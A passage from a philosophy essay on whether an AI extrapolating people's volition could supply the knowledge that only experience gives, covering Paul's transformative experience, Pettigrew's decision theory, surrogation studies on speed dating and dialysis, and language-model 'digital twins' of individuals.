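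Deprivation and culture are the most likely of the four to work as hidden motives. A rich man may sincerely say that he works for his children when he is really still afraid of being poor. Piper doubts that the man would stop wanting money if he thought about his childhood. He might congratulate himself on how far he has come and want money even more, or the desire might be too deeply embedded in his character to remove.

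Brandt accepted that some desires, learned firmly enough at an early age, would resist any amount of reflection. He wrote, "By my definition these qualify as rational." Sennett applies this to a man who still cannot control his drinking after losing his family, his job and his friends. If no information weakens his desire to drink, Brandt has to call it rational. Sennett suggests that desires unaffected by information might instead be neither rational nor irrational. That would avoid the oddity of calling the man's desire rational, but it would not give an AI any grounds for disregarding it.

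The test may also remove desires that do no harm. Brandt considered this objection in a passage that Piper quotes in the chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism*. People learn to like Christmas carols and to love their mothers partly by association. These feelings might conceivably weaken if someone kept reminding themselves that the carol is not the holiday, or that their mother is not the comfort she once provided. If that made the feelings irrational, nearly every learned desire would be irrational.

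Brandt answered that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeated reflection "would actually diminish it", and that being able to imagine it fading is not enough. Piper objects that "would" still refers to an imagined situation, so Brandt has not really separated the actual from the conceivable. This objection seems hasty, because we can know without dropping either that a wine glass would break on stone and a steel cup would not, even though we can imagine the cup breaking. Brandt can draw his distinction, but if a man's love of carols really would fade, it still counts as irrational, and it is unclear what is wrong with it.

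### Would it survive, or should it?

Hubin (1991), in *Irrational Desires*, makes this point with two examples. Someone wants tripe for dinner but would lose the appetite for it after thinking vividly and repeatedly about where tripe comes from. Someone else wants to spend their life with a partner but would lose that desire if they knew every thought the partner has ever had. Squeamishness or insecurity could explain these reactions. Neither person seems to have a reason to change their plans, particularly if they will never have to face that information.

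Hubin adds that vivid awareness of the facts might cause a chemical change in the brain that destroyed the person's capacity to want anything. That would not show that their earlier desires were irrational. Hubin argues that we should ask whether a desire *should* disappear, not whether it would. An investor who wants shares in a company that is about to crash clearly should lose interest when she learns the truth, because she wants them only to make money. But the tripe lover may have no further aim by which to judge the desire.

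Sennett also argues that if information can remove a desire, this does not show that the desire depended on a mistake. Drugs and conditioning can change desires too, and some therapies that present people with facts also rely on relaxation.

Brandt gave two reasons for caring about the test anyway. The first is that people prefer rational desires, because they feel a kind of discord when their desires conflict with what they know. The second is that irrational desires tend to make people less happy. Hubin accepts that these are good reasons for most people, but points out that they depend on what people already want. Brandt himself conceded that his argument fails for anyone "uninterested in happiness or avoiding dissonance".

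### Betty's disapproval

If we have to explain why Betty would give up her cause by what she already wants, her own attitudes may be enough. Her passion comes from wanting to impress Beatrice. If she disapproves of commitments with that motive, she would abandon this one once she knew where it came from. The argument needs this disapproval, although Carlsmith does not mention it in describing the case.

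Suppose Nora joined a river clean-up campaign to impress a friend. Learning this about herself gives her no reason to stop, because she sees nothing wrong with that motive and wants the river clean. Fred does have a reason to stop, because Yudkowsky specifies that he believes hatred never justifies killing. Without that belief, Fred might agree that he hates Steve and kill him anyway.

The argument therefore relies on an evaluative premise, but the premise is Betty's own. The AI needs to know that she disapproves of such motives, which is a fact about her psychology, but not whether impressing a friend really is a bad reason to support a cause. Someone who thinks there are no evaluative facts can accept this, so the account is not yet circular.

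It is harder to explain why Betty's disapproval should outweigh her passion for the cause. Carlsmith raises this problem with the example of Harriet, who has a sadistic desire for a co-worker to suffer and wishes she didn't. Both are desires, and the second doesn't obviously have more authority just because it is about the first. Betty's disapproval could also have an unflattering origin. Perhaps her father looked down on people who try to impress their friends, and she adopted his attitude to impress him. If wanting to impress people discredits her passion, it should discredit her disapproval too.

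The origin of a belief matters for a more obvious reason. If Fred chose box A by tossing a coin, the toss gave him no reason to think the diamond was there, because the coin would have landed the same way wherever the diamond was. A realist can make the same criticism of Betty. She would have taken up any cause that Beatrice admired, good or bad, so her passion is no evidence that this one is good. But if no evaluative facts exist independently of people's attitudes, there was no such fact for her to be wrong about. Carlsmith asks what would count as a bias about values in that case. He also observes that people would have become attached to a different hometown or family if they had grown up elsewhere, which few would see as a reason to love their own family less.

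For a subjectivist, the best case for dropping Betty's cause is that her disapproval is settled and she would stand by it after learning where it too came from. Nora's campaign passes the same test, and an AI that dropped it because of how it began would be imposing a standard she does not hold.

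## Choosing to become a parent: knowledge that comes only from experience

An AI could tell Fred where the diamond is, or Betty why she joined her cause, in one sentence. Ruth, the engineer with the offer in Singapore, had already accepted an accurate forecast that she would be lonely, but she still didn't know what a year of loneliness would be like, and an AI may not have been able to tell her. If no description could have conveyed this, an AI could supply every fact that can be written down and still leave out something that might have changed her mind.

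### Mary and the color red

The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a scientist, Mary, who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. From black-and-white books and television lectures, she has learned everything about the physical world, including how light, eyes and brains work. Jackson thought that when she left the room and saw something red for the first time, she would learn what it is like to see red. Since she already knew all the physical facts, he concluded that physics leaves something out.

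Lewis (1988), in *What Experience Teaches*, accepted that Mary gains something when she sees red, but he thought it was an ability to remember, imagine and recognize the experience, not a fact. Similarly, someone could memorize every truth about balance and still fall off a bicycle. Lewis's own example was Vegemite, a salty Australian spread he had never tasted. He thought that no lessons, however thorough, would teach him what it was like. Raymont (1999), in *The Know-How Response to Jackson's Knowledge Argument*, defends Jackson against Lewis's reply. Another possibility is that Mary comes to know a fact she already knew in a new way.

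These views have different implications for the "knew more" clause. If Jackson is right, Mary learns a new fact when she sees red, so she knows more in the plainest sense. But an AI that taught her all of physics would not have taught her that fact. If Lewis is right, no additional facts of any kind can supply what she lacks. The AI would have to improve her imagination, which is closer to teaching a skill than to correcting a belief. Arbital's version of the clause, which refers to "declarative facts", would then not cover this improvement at all. And if Mary learns an old fact in a new way, she already knew all the facts before she left the room, but she still needed to see red.

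### The pineapple

Sobel's example is a person who would love pineapple but has never tasted it. This person could read about the fruit's sugars and acids, and even accept that they would like pineapple, without knowing what it tastes like.

Sobel thinks that when someone has the wrong idea of an option, they desire it as they falsely imagine it. The extra information should correct that idea by covering everything about the option, including what it would feel like. Sobel also notes that Lewis's theory of value requires the idealized person to have completely accurate powers of imagination, but not to know every truth. This fits Lewis's account of Mary, who lacked the power to imagine red.

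This partly answers Carlsmith's question about which facts are relevant. The boiling point of lead would not give anyone a better idea of what eating pineapple is like, so the AI can leave it out. But knowing how everything feels would not be enough, because it would not help Fred tell the diamond from an undetectable glass copy.

Pineapple is an easy case because tasting it changes so little. The person probably liked sweet fruit already, and now likes one more kind.

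### The vampire and the parent

In *Becoming a Vampire* (2014), the first chapter of the book *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul asks readers to imagine that they have one chance to become vampires. A painless bite would give them immortality, strength and new senses, but they would have to avoid the sun and drink blood, though only from cows and chickens. All their friends have done it and say they would never go back. If anyone asks for details, the friends reply that a mere human can't understand.

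Readers can't compare what the two lives would be like, because they know only one of them. They also have reason to be wary of advice from their friends, who now have a vampire's preferences. Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, adds that the bite itself may have distorted those preferences.

People who are bitten learn what it is like to be a vampire, and the bite also changes what they care about. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what something is like and they could not have learned this any other way. She calls it personally transformative if it changes their core preferences or their sense of who they are.

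Eating durian, a pungent Southeast Asian fruit, is normally transformative only in the epistemic sense. Some people love the taste and others find it disgusting, so a tourist who has never tried it can't tell whether they would prefer it to pineapple. But whichever fruit they choose for breakfast, they will care about the same things at lunch. Other experiences can change a person's values, and Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, gives divorce and therapy as examples. Paul reserves the term "transformative experience" for experiences that both change a person's values and teach them something they could only learn firsthand. She thinks having a first child usually does both.

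Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, builds her main argument on the epistemic part. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People ordinarily decide whether to have a child by comparing what it would be like for them to have one with what it would be like to remain childless.
2. Nobody can know what it is like to have a child of their own before having one.
3. Someone who doesn't know what an experience is like can't rationally judge how good or bad it would be for them.
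4. Someone who can't judge how good or bad an outcome would be can't rationally choose by comparing it with the alternatives.
5. So nobody can rationally decide for or against a first child in the ordinary way.

Paul argues that people can't know beforehand what having a child will be like because so much is new at once: the birth, the exhaustion, the hormonal changes in both parents, and the attachment to a particular child whom nobody has met yet. Babysitting a niece involves little of this. She returns to Mary to connect knowing what something is like with judging its value. Mary can't tell whether seeing red will thrill or terrify her, and even if she somehow knew that it would frighten her, she wouldn't know how badly.

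One rule for choosing when one knows very little is maximin, which means picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. But people can't apply it without some idea of how bad each outcome would be. Listing "Vegemite tastes delicious" and "Vegemite tastes disgusting" as the possibilities doesn't help, because the words don't convey how delicious or how disgusting it would be. A prospective parent might still guess correctly, but Paul thinks they would have no rational basis for the guess.

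The conclusion applies equally to deciding to have children and deciding not to. Someone could still rationally have a child for other reasons, such as to get an heir or more help on the farm, as many people once did. But Paul thinks most people today also want to base the choice on what their own life would be like.

### Is partial knowledge enough?

Some readers reject the conclusion. *My thoughts on L. A. Paul's "Transformative Experience"* (2025), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, repeats its author's view from a dozen years earlier that people can decide rationally whether to try to have a child.

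The weakest premise is probably that people can't judge the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, point out that most of us don't know what it is like to spend a year in a maximum-security prison with no human contact, yet we can tell it would be bad. They also describe a dog on a beach chasing a seagull, shaking himself dry and wagging his tail. Anyone watching can see he is having a good time, though no human knows what it is like to be a dog.

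Similar experiences provide evidence too. Vegemite is intensely salty and savory, so someone who hates anchovies, soy sauce and Parmesan has good reason to expect to dislike it. A childless kindergarten teacher who loves looking after children, and doesn't much mind the unpleasant parts, knows something about how he would find parenthood. (He can also ask parents, which raises questions of its own.)

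Dougherty and colleagues think Paul's examples get much of their force from our not knowing which experience we will have, which is a more familiar kind of ignorance than not knowing what an experience is like. A prospective parent doesn't know whether they will feel elation or postnatal depression. Someone who sees a gray sky doesn't know whether they will walk home wet or dry, although they know what both are like. Decision theory is designed to deal with uncertainty about which outcome will occur.

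Other critics argue that people can know in advance at least part of what parenthood is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes several of their arguments. Elizabeth Harman suggests that raising a much younger sibling gives someone some evidence of what being a parent is like. Sharadin (2015) observes that parents typically lose sleep and money, and that philosophy graduate students already know what both are like. Amy Kind thinks that a person with a good imagination could start from babysitting and imagine their way to parenthood in steps. Nomy Arpaly blames our "crappy" imaginations, which overlook details we could have worked out, such as the fact that if a giraffe drank coffee, it would be cold by the time it reached the stomach.

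Paul replies that if looking after a sibling was similar enough to parenthood, then Harman had already had the transformative experience, and parenthood would not be one for her. This preserves the claim that nobody can know what a transformative experience is like beforehand, but mostly by definition, and it leaves open how many prospective parents the claim applies to. Paul's case is stronger for someone deaf from birth who is considering a cochlear implant, because nothing in his life is much like hearing.

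Even so, the critics seem right that people can often roughly estimate how good or bad an unfamiliar experience would be. Paul's argument works only if no rational estimate is possible. But a rough estimate would not satisfy the "knew more" clause, which is about what people would want if they knew.

### Uncertain about one's own values

In *Transformative experience and decision theory*, Pettigrew shows how to choose with only a rough estimate. Decision theory already deals with uncertainty about the world, such as whether a coin will land heads. Pettigrew proposes treating uncertainty about one's own utilities, the numbers that measure how much one values each outcome, in the same way. A person lists the utilities an outcome might have for them and gives each a probability. They can do this without knowing what the outcome feels like, because the possible utilities are just numbers.

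Suppose Hannah is deciding whether to have a child. She knows that staying childless is worth 3 to her. She thinks there is a 0.6 chance that parenthood would be worth 10 to her and a 0.4 chance that it would be worth −5. Its expected value is then:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 6 − 2 = 4

Since 4 is more than 3, she should have the child.

But suppose that parenthood would in fact be worth −5 to her. Her choice was still reasonable, just as it can be reasonable to take a bet that loses. The "knew more" clause, however, goes by what she would choose if she knew the true value. She would then compare −5 with 3, so her extrapolated volition is to stay childless. For another woman with the same evidence, to whom parenthood would be worth 10, the rational choice and the extrapolated volition are the same.

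If Hannah could find out the true value of having a child before choosing, she would have one if it was 10 and otherwise stay childless. Her expected value would then be 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 3 = 7.2, compared with 4 if she chooses without knowing, so the missing knowledge is worth 3.2 to her.

Her decision depends heavily on the 0.6 chance of the good outcome. If the chance were only 0.5, the expected value of parenthood would fall to 2.5 and she should stay childless. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a related worry from the philosopher Sarah Moss. Suppose half of all people who give birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who might decline one can't just assume that her own chance is 50%. Hannah may likewise unknowingly belong to a group for which the general figure is wrong.

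Paul has a different objection. The probabilities have to come from other people's lives, and she thinks that making such a personal choice on that basis is inauthentic, like obeying a morality whose values one doesn't share. Pettigrew replies with a survey in which 70% of people assign a high value to being a parent and 30% a low one. A reader of the survey might reasonably put their own chance of valuing parenthood highly at 70%. But they would drop that figure if they learned that the people surveyed had drastically different values from theirs in every other part of life. So they were using the survey to find out about themselves, not simply following the majority.

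Pettigrew has the stronger argument here. A choice can be authentic because it serves the person's own values, even if the evidence about those values comes from elsewhere. Dougherty and colleagues make much the same distinction between imagining an experience from the inside and aiming to satisfy one's own preferences.

An AI might not need to rely on surveys. Paul accepts that someone with a perfect physical duplicate could use decision theory if the duplicate had a child and then told them how much to value the experience. She sets this aside as science fiction, which is fair for people making real decisions now. But Yudkowsky's AI is supposed to build a model that predicts how a person decides, and a sufficiently accurate model might provide the same information as the duplicate. The AI would then know whether parenthood was worth 10 or −5 to Hannah, even though she still wouldn't know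 what it is like.

### Before and after

So far, Hannah's values have stayed the same, and she has only been unsure what they are. Pettigrew's other main example removes that uncertainty. Someone considering adopting a child currently values time with friends more than time with family. Adopting would mean much more time with family and would reverse that preference.

Call him Daniel, and suppose that he knows exactly how much he would value each life:

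| | Life as a parent | Life without children |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel's values now | 2 | 6 |
| His values later, if he adopts | 9 | 1 |
| His values later, if he doesn't adopt | 2 | 6 |

By his present values, Daniel should not adopt. But whether or not he adopts, he will think he chose correctly. Hannah's 10 and −5 were competing guesses about a single value, and with more knowledge she could tell which was correct. Daniel's 2 and 9 are both correct, because they are his judgments of parenthood before and after becoming a parent. He already knows both, and knowing them doesn't settle which one he should follow. So, as Randell points out, Pettigrew's treatment of uncertainty is not a full solution by itself.

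To handle changing values, Pettigrew proposes a weighted sum of how much a person values an outcome at different times. Let *w* be the weight on Daniel's present values, with the rest on his later ones:

value of adopting = *w* × 2 + (1 − *w*) × 9

Not adopting is worth 6 whatever the weights, because his values wouldn't change. With equal weights, adopting is worth 5.5, so he should not adopt. If his present values get only a quarter of the weight, adopting is worth 7.25 and he should. Adopting becomes the better choice when the weight on his present values falls below 3/7, or about 43%.

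Pettigrew leaves the weights open. One possibility is to give less weight to a future self whose values are very different. This would let a left-wing voter ignore the right-wing views she might hold in thirty years, which sounds sensible. But it would also let Daniel dismiss the parent's point of view just because he isn't a parent yet, and Pettigrew thinks something has gone wrong if he decides against adopting on that basis. Asking Daniel which values he would prefer to have doesn't settle the weights either, because he is glad to put friends first now and would be glad to put family first as a parent.

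The sum also assumes that a 2 now and a 9 later are on the same scale. Paul doubts that such comparisons are possible, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's description of her 2022 reply to Pettigrew's later work. She also objects that the method treats a person's future selves like other people. Randell objects to Pettigrew's use of the gambles someone would accept to get an outcome as a measure of how much they value it. Danger is part of what makes climbing worthwhile for mountaineers, and Randell argues that the same is true of the risks in some transformative choices. In such cases, a person's choices among gambles may not show how much they value the outcome.

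In a talk for the website Edge, Paul describes someone who is happily child-free and has no wish to change. All the research shows that if they had a child, they would come to think parenthood the best way to live. If they aim only for the highest value, they should replace their present self with the parent. Paul finds this alienating, and some people would refuse. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit a fortune and expects it to corrupt him. He tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. He may know how content the rich man would be, but he still refuses to let the rich man's values count.

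### Choosing in order to find out

Paul proposes in *Becoming a Vampire* that people should ask themselves whether they want to discover who they'll become. They can answer this question before they know what the new life is like. Paul calls this kind of discovery revelation, and thinks it can be valuable even when the experience involves suffering. People can also rationally choose not to find out.

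1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) describes a related view, that people can act on reasons they don't yet fully grasp, called "proleptic" reasons. For example, someone who takes a music appreciation class to learn what is valuable about classical music must already care a little about it. A person could choose parenthood in the same way.

Curiosity alone seems too weak to settle the matter. Having a child, joining the army and emigrating would all show Daniel who he could become, so curiosity gives him no reason to choose one over the others. It would be strange for Hannah to ignore a 40% chance of −5 because she was curious, though she could reasonably add a point or two to parenthood's score for the discovery. The music student has a better reason, because she already cares about what she hopes to understand. A similar reason might apply to someone who is drawn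 to family life, but less so to Daniel, who at present would rather see his friends.

If the AI extrapolating Daniel's volition gave him the knowledge that comes with parenthood, it would also remove any wish to discover what parenthood is like, just as the fully informed moviegoer has no wish to look up the session times. The AI would have to work out, following Railton, what the informed Daniel would want for the actual Daniel, who may still be curious.

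### Can the knowledge come without the change?

Yudkowsky's procedure replaces a person's beliefs and holds their values fixed. It needs only a small adjustment for someone who has never tasted pineapple, because they have not yet formed a preference about the taste and the AI can predict what it would be. Even that adjustment may not work for parenthood. Paul thinks that learning what an experience is like can itself change a person's values. If so, the AI can't give Daniel a parent's knowledge without changing his present values.

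The informed Daniel would then judge by a parent's values. He would want a child if he knew what having one was like, but it may be equally true that he would want to be a vampire if he had been bitten. His approval might show that he had understood something about family life, or only that the experience had changed him, as heroin might.

A person can know what an experience is like without still having the values they held during it. A woman who has left a strict religious community may vividly remember what it was like to believe, but no longer want anything she wanted then. If Lewis is right that knowing what an experience is like is an ability to remember, imagine and recognize it, she still has that ability. A model of Daniel might similarly be able to imagine parenthood accurately while caring most about his friends. But the AI's designers would have decided that the model should judge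 by his present values, and nothing Daniel learned about parenthood would justify that decision.

Crockett's 2026 entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science leaves open whether learning what an experience is like has to come before the change in values or whether the two may happen together. Researchers can rarely produce transformative experiences on demand, although studies of psychedelic drugs have recorded both the learning and the change in values. According to the John Templeton Foundation, Paul and her colleague Xie are surveying expectant parents before and after the birth to see whether they feel the experience taught them something profound that they could not have learned otherwise. The survey could show how often new parents' values change along with what they know, but not whether the earlier or the later values should decide.

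## The speed-dating experiment: other people's reports in place of experience

Hannah can't learn what parenthood is like before having a child, but she can ask parents how they find it, and their answers might tell her how much she would like it. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert recommends this method, which he calls surrogation. A person asks someone who is going through an event how they feel, and expects to feel much the same, instead of trying to imagine the event.

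Gilbert and three colleagues tested the method on speed dates in a 2009 study in *Science*. Female undergraduates each had a five-minute date with one of eight male students. Before the date, some of the women saw the man's photograph and a short profile with details such as his age, height, hometown and favorite movie, book and food. The others saw only another woman's rating, from 1 to 100, of how much she had enjoyed her own date with him. Each woman predicted the rating she would give. She then saw the information she had missed, went on the date and rated it.

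Seeing the rating cut the error in the women's forecasts by 49%, according to Time's *Your neighbor probably knows better than you do what you will like* (2009). Yet National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* reports that 75% of the women thought the profile would have given them a better forecast than the rating for the date they had just had, and 84% thought the same about a future date.

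The sample was small. Both outlets report 33 women, but the abstract, which Bownds (2009) reproduces in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, gives 25. Probably eight women supplied the ratings, one for each man, and the other 25 made the predictions.

In Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009), Gilbert concludes that another person's enjoyment is a better guide than "knowing anything about the experience itself". The experiment does not support such a broad claim. It is hard to guess how a man talks from his height and favorite food, and a film of him on another date might have been more useful than the rating. All the women also knew the rating by the time they sat down. If hearing that someone else enjoyed a man's company makes his next date enjoy it more, the rating may have partly caused the enjoyment it seemed to predict.

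A second experiment gave people more information. Eighty-eight students each wrote a story, supposedly so that another student could use it to assign them one of three personality types. Half of them read full descriptions of the types and predicted how they would feel about each result. The others made their prediction knowing only how one earlier student had felt about getting type C, the least flattering. Everyone then got type C. The students who knew the earlier student's reaction made prediction errors 63% smaller than those who had read the descriptions.

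Nobody seems to have repeated the speed-dating experiment itself. In a 2015 follow-up, *Predicting what we will like*, Eggleston, Wilson and colleagues, including Gilbert, concluded more cautiously that people sometimes predict better from a stranger's reaction than from a description, and that a stranger is sometimes as good a guide as a friend.

In the passages of the original paper that Bownds quotes, Gilbert and his colleagues say that other people's reactions are the better guide when people differ little and imagine the event badly, but that people should trust their imagination when they differ a lot and imagine it well. Gilbert thinks people are mostly alike. He predicts in Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) that two strangers who ranked every human experience from best to worst would produce lists with "99 percent overlap". But if parents differ as much as Hannah's two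 guesses about herself, one parent's answer won't help her much unless she knows that parent is like her.

### Patients and the public

People can usually tell whether they will find sushi pleasant or disgusting, but *Do We Know What We Enjoy?* reports that they tend to overestimate how strongly and how long they will feel about future events. These errors matter more when the event is a serious illness.

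In *My Imagination Versus Your Feelings*, Walsh and Ayton (2009) asked 591 people, nearly all students, to imagine that a doctor had just told them they were ill and to predict how happy they would be a year later, on a scale from 1 to 9. Some read that they had kidney failure and would need dialysis. Others read only that ten people with the same, unnamed condition reported an average happiness of 6.5. A third group read both the diagnosis and the average.

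The 6.5 came from real kidney patients. The respondents rated their own current happiness only slightly higher, at 6.8 on average. Respondents who read only about dialysis predicted the lowest happiness. Those who saw only the patients' rating predicted the highest, but even they expected to be less happy than the patients.

Walsh and Ayton count a prediction as accurate if it is close to 6.5, since they could not measure how happy the respondents themselves would be after a year with kidney disease. This makes the benefit of the rating hard to judge, because people who have just read "6.5" may simply pick a number near it. Another group, given a made-up rating of 2.5, predicted lower happiness than people who had read only about dialysis. In a later study, respondents relied no more on the ratings of 1,000 patients than on the ratings of ten.

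Patients may really be happier than outsiders expect. They get used to dialysis, and healthy people may not foresee this. Healthy people may also focus only on the disease and forget that patients still have friends and hobbies. Walsh and Ayton describe a study by Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson that supports the first explanation. Exercises that drew people's attention to adaptation made their forecasts less gloomy, while exercises that reminded them of the rest of life had little effect.

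But patients may also use the scale differently. A woman who spends three mornings a week beside people sicker than she is might call her life a 7 when she would once have called the same life a 5. Walsh and Ayton say their design avoids this problem because nobody rates their happiness both before and after the illness. That seems wrong, because the 6.5 comes from people who already have the illness and may have changed how they use the scale.

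An AI would have to know which explanation is correct. If patients adapt, a healthy person who knew more would be less afraid of kidney disease. If patients use the scale differently, the healthy person's fear is at least partly justified, and the AI should adjust the ratings before relying on them. Walsh and Ayton's figures do not show which explanation is correct, and ten patients are too few to establish much about either.

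Patients may also care about things other than happiness. A man on dialysis might truthfully rate his happiness at 6.5 and still be willing to give up five years of life for working kidneys. If so, a perfect forecast of his happiness would not be enough to work out what he wants.

### Glad to be a parent

In the previous section, Elizabeth Harman suggested that raising a sibling can show someone what parenthood is like. In *Transformative experiences and reliance on moral testimony* (2015), she argues that a woman can decide rationally even if nothing can show her this beforehand. She can rely on what other people tell her about the value of pregnancy and parenthood. This challenges Paul's premise that people can't judge the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. (Whether people can also rely on being told what is right is a separate question.)

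Harman considers the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses because they are glad their children exist. Suppose Teresa gave up work she loved when her son Leo was born, slept badly for years and lost touch with most of her friends. She would never wish Leo away, and when Hannah asks whether having a child was good for her, she says it was the best thing she ever did. Harman thinks Teresa can reasonably be glad that Leo exists even if her own life is worse as a result. If Teresa doesn't distinguish being glad he exists from being better off, she will tell Hannah how she feels about Leo rather than how having him affected her own life.

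Harman accepts that testimony can go wrong in this way, but still thinks it is generally reasonable to rely on what people say about the value of their lives. Hannah could also ask better questions, such as how Teresa slept last week, when she last saw a friend and how she felt at four o'clock yesterday, instead of whether she is glad she had a child.

Asking better questions helps less if the experience has changed what people care about. Five minutes with a stranger is unlikely to change what a woman wants from a date, so the two women in the experiment were probably judging by similar standards. But adopting would change Daniel's standards, and he already knows that he would come to agree with the parents he asked. He would learn nothing new from their testimony, though it could help Hannah find out which of her two guesses is correct.

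### Knowing how much, without knowing what it is like

Suppose a woman in Gilbert's experiment saw only the number 80. She could predict fairly well how much she would enjoy the date without knowing what it would be like, or even whether the man was funny, shy or handsome.

*Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* proposes measuring how well people can imagine a future experience by how well they predict their own happiness. But an accurate forecast does not prove that someone has imagined the experience accurately, because the women who saw only a rating predicted well with almost nothing to imagine. The measure makes sense when people have only their imagination to go on.

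An extrapolation may need only the forecast. Working out what Hannah would choose if she knew more took only a number for each outcome, without simulating her sitting up all night with a crying baby.

The accurate forecast of Ruth's loneliness in Singapore covered only what she would feel, not how much she would mind. She seems to be a counterexample because that forecast was not enough. If she had also known, and believed, that she would rate the year 2 out of 10, it is less clear that knowing what the loneliness was like would have further affected her decision.

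Still, a single number can leave out things that matter. Someone might enjoy a calm career and an exciting one equally, and choose between them by what kind of life they want. They might need to know what each is like before they could have a preference. A low rating could also come from a feeling the person would disown. If Ruth would dislike Singapore only because she looked down on her colleagues, an AI that used her rating would give weight to her snobbery.

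A number that is good enough for the AI may also fail to move the person. Sidgwick's champagne drinkers already knew that they would feel terrible in the morning. An AI could correctly predict that they would stop drinking if they fully felt this in advance, and still fail to persuade them to stop.

### Models that imitate one person

The AI still has to find the right number for a particular person. People often guess what others want by assuming that others are like themselves. In *Surrogate utility estimation by long-term partners and unfamiliar dyads*, participants said how many years of life they would trade for better health, and predicted their partner's answers. They would give up 12.5 years on average and predicted 13.1 for their partner. The predictions were not significantly different from the partners' real answers on average, but that average can hide many wrong guesses about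 individuals. Participants' predictions also correlated with their own choices at 0.42, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This may be because partners are alike, but participants were probably also projecting their own preferences.

Several research groups have built language models, often called digital twins, that imitate particular people. The researchers give a model a detailed record of what someone has said about themselves, and it answers new questions as that person would.

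Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built models of 1,052 American adults. Each person talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours and completed surveys. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 used these records to predict people's answers to questions on subjects such as politics, religion and family. Its predictions matched their answers 72.8% of the time.

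Always choosing the most common answer would have been right 59.3% of the time. People who answered the same questions again two weeks later agreed with themselves 79.5% of the time. The model's accuracy was therefore about two-thirds of the way from the first figure to the second. An earlier version of the study reported 85%, but *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this was a percentage of people's own consistency. Calculated the same way, the new figure is about 92%.

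*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reported much weaker results. The researchers gave their models people's answers to more than 500 questions. The same people then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing they were to share a particular article. The researchers measured accuracy by how close the model's answer was to the person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, an answer of 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.833. They also measured correlation, which shows whether the model's answers tend to be higher for people who gave higher answers.

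| What the prediction used | Park and colleagues: same answer | Peng and colleagues: closeness | Peng and colleagues: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the individual | 59.3% (most common answer) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Detailed personal record | 72.8% | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | – | – |

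With the personal record, accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.734 for a model with no information about the person and 0.629 for random guessing. The record helped more with correlation. Peng and colleagues illustrate how this can happen using two people who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. A model given only their demographic details might predict 3 for both. Given their full records, it might predict 3 and 5. Each prediction is still off by one point, but together they now correctly show which person feels less in control.

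The two studies' results differ partly because Park and colleagues asked about familiar social attitudes. The interviews contained the answers to about one in ten of their questions and gave some basis for inferring about four in ten. Peng and colleagues tested people on new material, which is closer to what an extrapolation has to do. They mainly used GPT-4.1, an older model, but several newer ones did no better. Correlations were lower when people judged something as good or bad, the kind of judgment that matters most here.

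The records were also little help in predicting what people did with real money. Park and colleagues had participants play five economic games, which involved choices such as deciding how much money to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model with the full record was wrong by 0.29 on average, while predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28.

Results are better when the record and the test come from the same survey. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) used a long-running German household survey to build models of 500 people, then tested the models on 183 questions left out of the data used to build them. The best accuracy, measured by closeness to the real answers, was 78.8%. The best correlation was 0.59, much higher than Peng and colleagues found, but predicting someone's remaining answers to a survey is probably easier than predicting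 how they will react to something new.

A model can also do fairly well without knowing much about the individual. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), a study of personality questionnaires, found that models often stay close to what people in general would answer, so a low average error does not show that they have captured what sets any one person apart. Surrogation likewise succeeds because people are mostly alike. Hannah needs to know whether she in particular would love parenthood, and current models are weakest at predicting such individual differences.

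Researchers could test this by having a model predict how expectant parents will rate their lives a year after the birth, and then asking the parents. They couldn't similarly test what the parents would have wanted before the birth if they had known more, because there is no better-informed version of them from that time to ask.

Peng and colleagues found that their models tended to answer factual questions perfectly even when the people they imitated did not. This is a mistake in an imitation, but an extrapolation is supposed to know more than the original person. The models were also more trusting than the people they imitated, and more willing to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare. Someone might mistake such a model for a wiser version of the person, even though the extra trust and generosity came from the language model rather than from anything the person would have learned.

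## The adviser who has lived every life: holding all experiences in one mind

If people sometimes need to know what a life is like before they can prefer it to another, an adviser who is supposed to know what is best for them would have to know what every life open to them is like. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, examined how anyone could come to know this, and called the whole approach "unworkable". (Sobel has since defended the practice of improving people's information before consulting their desires.)

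### Living the lives in turn

Suppose Ruth's adviser has to compare three lives. In one, Ruth stays in Cork and sees her family every Sunday. In another, she runs an office in Singapore for thirty years. In the third, she enters a convent where the nuns rarely speak.

Sobel argues that people can evaluate some lives only by experiencing them. If so, reading a thorough report on each life wouldn't be enough for the adviser. The adviser could read that the nun finds peace in the silence and still have no idea what that peace is like. If Lewis was right that Mary lacked an ability rather than a fact, a longer report wouldn't help.

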